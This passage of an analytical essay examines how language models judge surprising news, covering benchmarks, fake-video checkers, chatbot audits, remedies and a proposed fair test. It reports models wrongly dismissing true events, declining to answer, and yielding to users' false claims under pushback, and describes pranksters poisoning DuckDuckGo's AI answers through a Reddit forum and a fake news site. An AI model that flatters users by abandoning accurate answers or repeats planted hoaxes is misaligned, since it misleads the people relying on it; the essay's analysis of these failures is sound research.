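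On GRACE's development questions, the system scored 45.3 overall with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5. Simply reading a wrong context usually kept Qwen from giving an answer it could produce by itself, and it answered correctly for only 8.2 per cent of these contexts. When it wrote notes first, it answered correctly for 67.0 per cent.

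Pham Van and Tran mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and gave the system the true proportion. With Qwen, the system beat the best existing method for each mixture by 21 to 26 points when no more than half the contexts were right. The advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100 per cent, where following the context is already the best policy.

These scores probably overstate the system's performance, because they come from questions that Pham Van and Tran used while developing it. They also tested it on ClashEval, registering their predictions in advance. The system beat most rivals, but with Llama it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the document and often declined to answer scored −9.5. About 89 per cent of the documents contained altered facts, which favours methods that ignore the documents. The system was also badly calibrated on this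 new material, giving its answers an average probability of 49 per cent when only 18 per cent were right.

The system doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which seriously limits its use for news from after the model's training cutoff. On questions about housing law, most of which the model got wrong, Qwen scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 when it simply read the text. A model's consistent answers can also mislead when a fact has changed. A model trained on data from 2024 might name Maduro as Venezuela's president six times out of six, and the system could count this as strong evidence against a report of his capture. GRACE doesn't test for such changes. The user also has to know roughly how often the context is right, which is easier for a company's own database than for the whole web.

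### True news that models called fake

Some systems use language models to check news, and their mistakes show how models handle strange but true stories. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking short videos. It uses GPT-4o, an older model, as two checkers. One examines the video's pictures and words without searching, and the other searches the web. A small trained model combines their verdicts.

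A true Chinese video reported that a man had fallen at a construction site and been pierced by a steel rod from the armpit to the back of the head. The first checker called this "a highly improbable scenario" and judged the video fake, although it had been told not to call a video false just because it was implausible if there were no signs of technical tampering. The second checker searched, found no matching report, and also concluded that the video was fake. Luo and colleagues point out that local outlets might have described the accident in other words, or that the limits on search dates might have excluded their stories.

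Both checkers counted the absence of news reports against a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the Moon. They were right to do so, since a large impact would be in the news everywhere. An accident on a building site might appear only in a local paper, but the checker that searched treated the absence of reports the same way in both cases.

The system also rejected a true video about Joe Biden. The video was dated 29 February 2024. The first checker treated that date as nonexistent and counted it as evidence against the video, but 2024 was a leap year.

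Luo and colleagues give counts of each checker's verdicts, from which we can work out both kinds of error:

| | True Chinese videos called fake | False Chinese videos called real | True English videos called fake | False English videos called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker without search | 6% | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| Checker with search | 40% | 29% | 51% | 14% |
| Whole system | 23% | 8% | 11% | 18% |

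The checker that searched caught more false videos in both languages, but it also rejected more true ones. On the Chinese videos, a "fake" verdict from the checker that didn't search multiplied the odds that a video was false by about 8.6, while the same verdict from the one that searched multiplied them by only 1.8. Treating failed searches as proof of fabrication would produce this pattern, but the counts can't show how many of the errors happened that way.

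Replacing GPT-4o with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus left the whole system's accuracy on the Chinese videos at about 85 per cent but changed the errors it made. It rejected fewer true videos (13 per cent, down from 23 per cent) and accepted more false ones (16 per cent, up from 8 per cent).

More than half of the Chinese test videos were false, which makes the original system look better than it would in ordinary use. In a feed of 950 true videos and 50 false ones, it would label about 262 videos fake at the same error rates, and 216 of those would be true.

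These rates cover all the true videos, not just the unusual ones. Lai's study of written articles comes closer to showing which true stories models wrongly label fake. In that study, GPT-5.2 made this mistake more often with entertainment news than with hard news. Sensational writing doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Lai had 50 true entertainment articles rewritten in a sober style, GPT-5.2 labelled 32 per cent of them fake, up from 22 per cent.

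Lai also examined the reasons that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave for 85 wrongful rejections. In about 41 per cent, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, and in about 32 per cent it distrusted entertainment journalism in general. A few cases involved both. Neither reason helps much in judging whether a particular story is true. For example, most people cannot check a report of a celebrity's divorce themselves, whether or not it is true.

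Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker specialising in entertainment corrected 77 of its 155 wrongful rejections. The model caught 53.9 per cent of fake articles with this instruction and 51.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So at least for this model, some of the doubt had not helped it catch fakes. With GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 wrongful rejections but caused 7 new ones.

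Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 1.5 per cent of the true entertainment articles, and Gemini 3 Flash only 1.0 per cent. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model for which Lai reports how many fake articles were rejected, so we can't tell whether Claude and Gemini distinguished true articles from fake ones or accepted nearly everything.

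## How can a model accept true surprises without believing false ones?

A chatbot that accepted everything it read would not have denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but it would repeat every hoax it found. If developers tell a model to be more suspicious of its sources, it will repeat fewer hoaxes but deny more real events. To reduce both errors, they have to make it better at distinguishing true reports from false ones.

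A model that defers to the user will accept false surprises along with true ones. Andrej Karpathy was right about the year when he argued with Gemini 3, but many people who argue with chatbots are wrong. International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back.

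### How a joke became a president's death

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The claim came from Search Assist, which uses AI to write short replies from web pages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49, which looked like a local television station in West Virginia, as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI. The site had taken the story from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where about 45,000 members post absurd claims for AI systems to pick up. Their favourite claim was that Vice-President JD Vance had died of rabies. In WKNA49's article, Vance had also bitten Trump. The forum posts and the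 article were therefore one source, and the ABC report added no evidence.

The lack of coverage from other news outlets should have exposed the mistake. A man of about 80 has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of dying in any given month, so a president's death isn't extremely improbable in itself. But journalists reported the error on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, and by then news sites around the world would have covered a real one. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist links to one or two sources for each answer. That may be enough for the height of a mountain, but a model should check a report of a president's death against what other outlets are reporting.

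The query was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death happened, just as WIRED's question assumed Maduro's capture. ChatGPT wrongly rejected the premise about Maduro, and Search Assist wrongly accepted the one about Trump. Checking the main news sites would have corrected both answers, while a fixed rule of always accepting or always rejecting the premise would have corrected only one.

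DuckDuckGo blamed deliberate trickery for the false result, fixed it and planned updates. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the outside models behind the company's AI tools, including small ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. Larger models might have noticed the joke, but they would have worked from the same web pages.

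### How chatbots do on false claims

Leading chatbots usually do better than this. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which all had internet access.

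NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with a correct denial or a challenge to the premise, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers, roughly 135 of 180, met this standard. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

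Some of the failures were partial. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph. NPR was right not to count this as a success, because many readers would have stopped before reaching that paragraph.

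The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. All these results depend on only 15 stories, each of which accounts for 12 of the 180 chatbot answers, so two or three unusually easy stories could have raised the chatbots' score noticeably. Google also objected that people rarely ask such questions.

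In late August, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported 39 major errors from five months of asking chatbots about fake content and false claims. Some models gave wrong answers even after Full Fact had published a correction, while others began answering correctly within days. We can't compare this result with NPR's because it is a count of errors, not a rate.

One of those errors involved a real but very unlikely accident, in which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. A chatbot accepted a picture of the damaged cabin as real, but Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that the picture was AI-generated and didn't match genuine photographs of the damage. The chatbot should have accepted that the accident happened and rejected the picture, as with the fake photographs of Maduro's capture.

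#### Tests with only one right answer

NPR's test can't measure how often a model rejects true stories, because every story in it was false. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture by saying "That didn't happen", and a program that gave that reply to all 30 of NPR's questions would have reached the right verdict every time.

A test made up only of true items has the opposite flaw. For the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked them to confirm whether each was real and identify details such as its location and date. All seven failed to identify where the photographs came from, according to RNZ (2025). But a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent on whether the photographs were real, and it would also have accepted the fake Ryanair cabin.

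### Remedies and what they cost

Most proposed remedies aim to stop models from denying real events. We also need to know whether these remedies make models more likely to believe false reports.

#### Stating the date and the time elapsed

The easiest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt and state how long ago the training data ended. The date alone is not enough, since Gemini 3 sometimes treated the correct date in its prompt as a future date. A model also has to work out what may have changed since its training data ended.

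In late May and early June 2025, public broadcasters asked four AI assistants who the Pope was. Fast Forward's *Why Getting Your News from AI Chatbots Is a Bad Idea* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died in April. A man in his late eighties has about a 1 in 7 chance of dying within a year. Even without any news, a model with year-old training data should therefore have assigned a substantial probability to Francis no longer being Pope.

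Elapsed time matters for rarer events too. If a prime minister has a 1 in 100,000 chance of resigning without warning on any given day, the chance of such a resignation within 15 months is about 1 in 220. A model that used the daily figure for the whole period would start with a prior more than 450 times too low.

Correcting the prior also makes a false report of a resignation more believable. That is acceptable because the lower prior was wrong, but it means the correction can't separate true reports from false ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues varied the date a model was given, so their experiments don't show whether stating the elapsed time explicitly would work better.

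#### Searching before denying

ChatGPT answered the Maduro question correctly once it searched, so searching before denying an event is an obvious improvement. But it also exposes a model to hoaxes. NewsGuard audited ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and again a year later. In between, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, their makers had given them web access and made them decline fewer questions. The Decoder gives the first two rows of these results, and the third is the remainder:

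| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

As refusals disappeared, the rate of repeating false claims rose by 17 points and the rate of debunking them rose by 14. The audit can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of answering more questions. It also tested only false claims, so it doesn't show how much web access helped with real events.

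Searching can mislead a model. In one example from the 2025 audit, six chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated news report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and several linked to the Pravda network, a Russian operation that creates false news sites (Euronews, 2025).

In the later NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The same can be true in the first hour after a real surprise. A model that searches early should therefore report how many independent sources it has found, and search again if the user returns to the subject.

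Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again. He finds that this usually produces a better answer, though he bases this on experience rather than an experiment. Unlike telling a chatbot that it is wrong, this request doesn't indicate which answer the user wants.

#### Saying "I have no record of this"

A model that can't search should answer "I have no record of this" instead of "this did not happen". Futurism reported that Meta's assistant made the stronger claim in 2024, when it denied that Trump had been shot.

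A model would have no record of an event after its training cutoff whether or not the event happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against the event. But if the model has checked the main news sites and found no report of a president's death, it has strong evidence that the president is alive and should say so.

The weaker statement is honest, but it doesn't help somebody who needs to know what happened. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports NewsGuard's explanation that chatbots used to cite their data cutoffs in reply to some questions. In 2024, chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the time, and such replies probably account for part of that figure.

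In its published system prompts for several 2025 models, Anthropic instructed Claude neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after its knowledge cutoff. In August 2026, OpenAI referred NPR to a passage in its latest Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In that passage, OpenAI instructs the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to "note when claims are disputed".

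These instructions are sensible, but they leave the hardest part, telling true reports from false ones, to the model. A model that can't search is right to neither agree nor deny, but if it still did so after searching, it would treat the true report of Maduro's capture the same way as the false report of Trump's death from rabies. Preferring reliable sources helps only if the model can recognise them, and WKNA49, which was unreliable, looked like a local television station.

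#### Training on surprising true events

Deleting bad examples hardly reduced Gemini's disbelief about dates, so developers may need to add good ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from Murray and colleagues, whose models wrongly rejected fewer real inventions after training on examples of real ones, and still rejected most false ones. But a model can remember who invented the lightning rod, whereas it has no memory of events after its cutoff and has to judge the sources.

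A model trained only on surprising events that really happened may learn that startling documents are always true, just as Tülu 3 learned that questions about inventions have false premises. The examples should therefore include hoaxes, and the right answer should depend on the evidence for each story. Google DeepMind's swapping experiment measured disbelief in real dates, so it doesn't show whether the copies that accepted the date had also become more gullible.

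### A fair test

A test of these remedies needs both true and false reports, and the mix affects the score. Suppose that three models judge 1,000 surprising reports, of which 900 are false. The first denies everything and gives every report a 1 per cent chance of being true. The second believes everything and says 99 per cent each time. The third weighs the evidence, and says 90 per cent when it accepts a report and 10 per cent when it rejects one. All the figures in this table are invented:

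| Model | Correct when 90% of reports are false | True reports rejected | False reports accepted | Correct when half are false | Brier score when half are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Believes everything | 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Weighs the evidence | 87% | 20% | 12% | 84% | 0.14 |

The model that denies every report scores 90 per cent only because 90 per cent of the reports are false, yet it beats the model that weighs the evidence. Scoring the stated probabilities doesn't solve this by itself. On the same 1,000 reports, the model that denies everything still does better, with a Brier score of 0.098 against 0.112 (lower is better).

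The third model loses because its probabilities suit a set in which about half the reports are true. If it had an adjustable prior, like Pham Van and Tran's system, the prior could be set to a tenth. This would divide the model's odds by nine and improve its Brier score to 0.067. The adjustment can help because the model's verdicts are informative. When it accepts a report, the odds that the report is true rise by a factor of 6.7. The first model's denials have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they give no information about whether a report is true.

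A fair test would pair each true report with a false one that seemed equally surprising beforehand. Prediction markets could help find the pairs. If two events both had a price of 2 cents and only one happened, the testers could write similar reports of both. Every event would have to come after the training cutoff of every model tested.

The models should judge each report twice, first without search and then with it. Without search, the true and false reports in a pair would look too alike to tell apart reliably, so a good model would give both a similar probability that isn't close to zero. With search, the two probabilities should move apart, and the size of the gap would show how well the model used what it found. The testers should publish how often the model rejects true reports and how often it believes false ones, so that people can work out how it would do on a different mix of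 the two.

The test should include hoaxes that really circulated, such as the rabies story, and true events that only local outlets covered, such as the construction accident that GPT-4o called fake. If the testers made up all the false reports, those reports would leave no trace online, and a model could pass by rejecting whatever it can't find. The testers should save the search results so that every model reads the same pages. They could also borrow NPR's practice of asking about each event both neutrally and as if it had happened.

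Each round would need new reports, because companies fix the failures that testers show them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those queries. The test would also have to be fairly large. With 100 pairs, a measured false rejection rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and halving that margin would take 400 pairs.

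None of the tests by NPR, NewsGuard, the Tow Center or Full Fact meets this standard. The study by 22 public broadcasters that included the question about the Pope doesn't meet it either, because it examined how well four assistants reported real news, including how they handled sources and context. According to DW, it found that they misrepresented the news 45 per cent of the time.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* measures one of the missing pieces, whether a model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found that the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. But the questions, which range from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, don't pair true surprises with false ones. Luo and colleagues' collection of short videos contains both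 true and false stories, and their counts give the error rates for each, with and without search. However, the researchers didn't match the stories for how surprising they were, so the results can't show how much of the disbelief was due to rarity.
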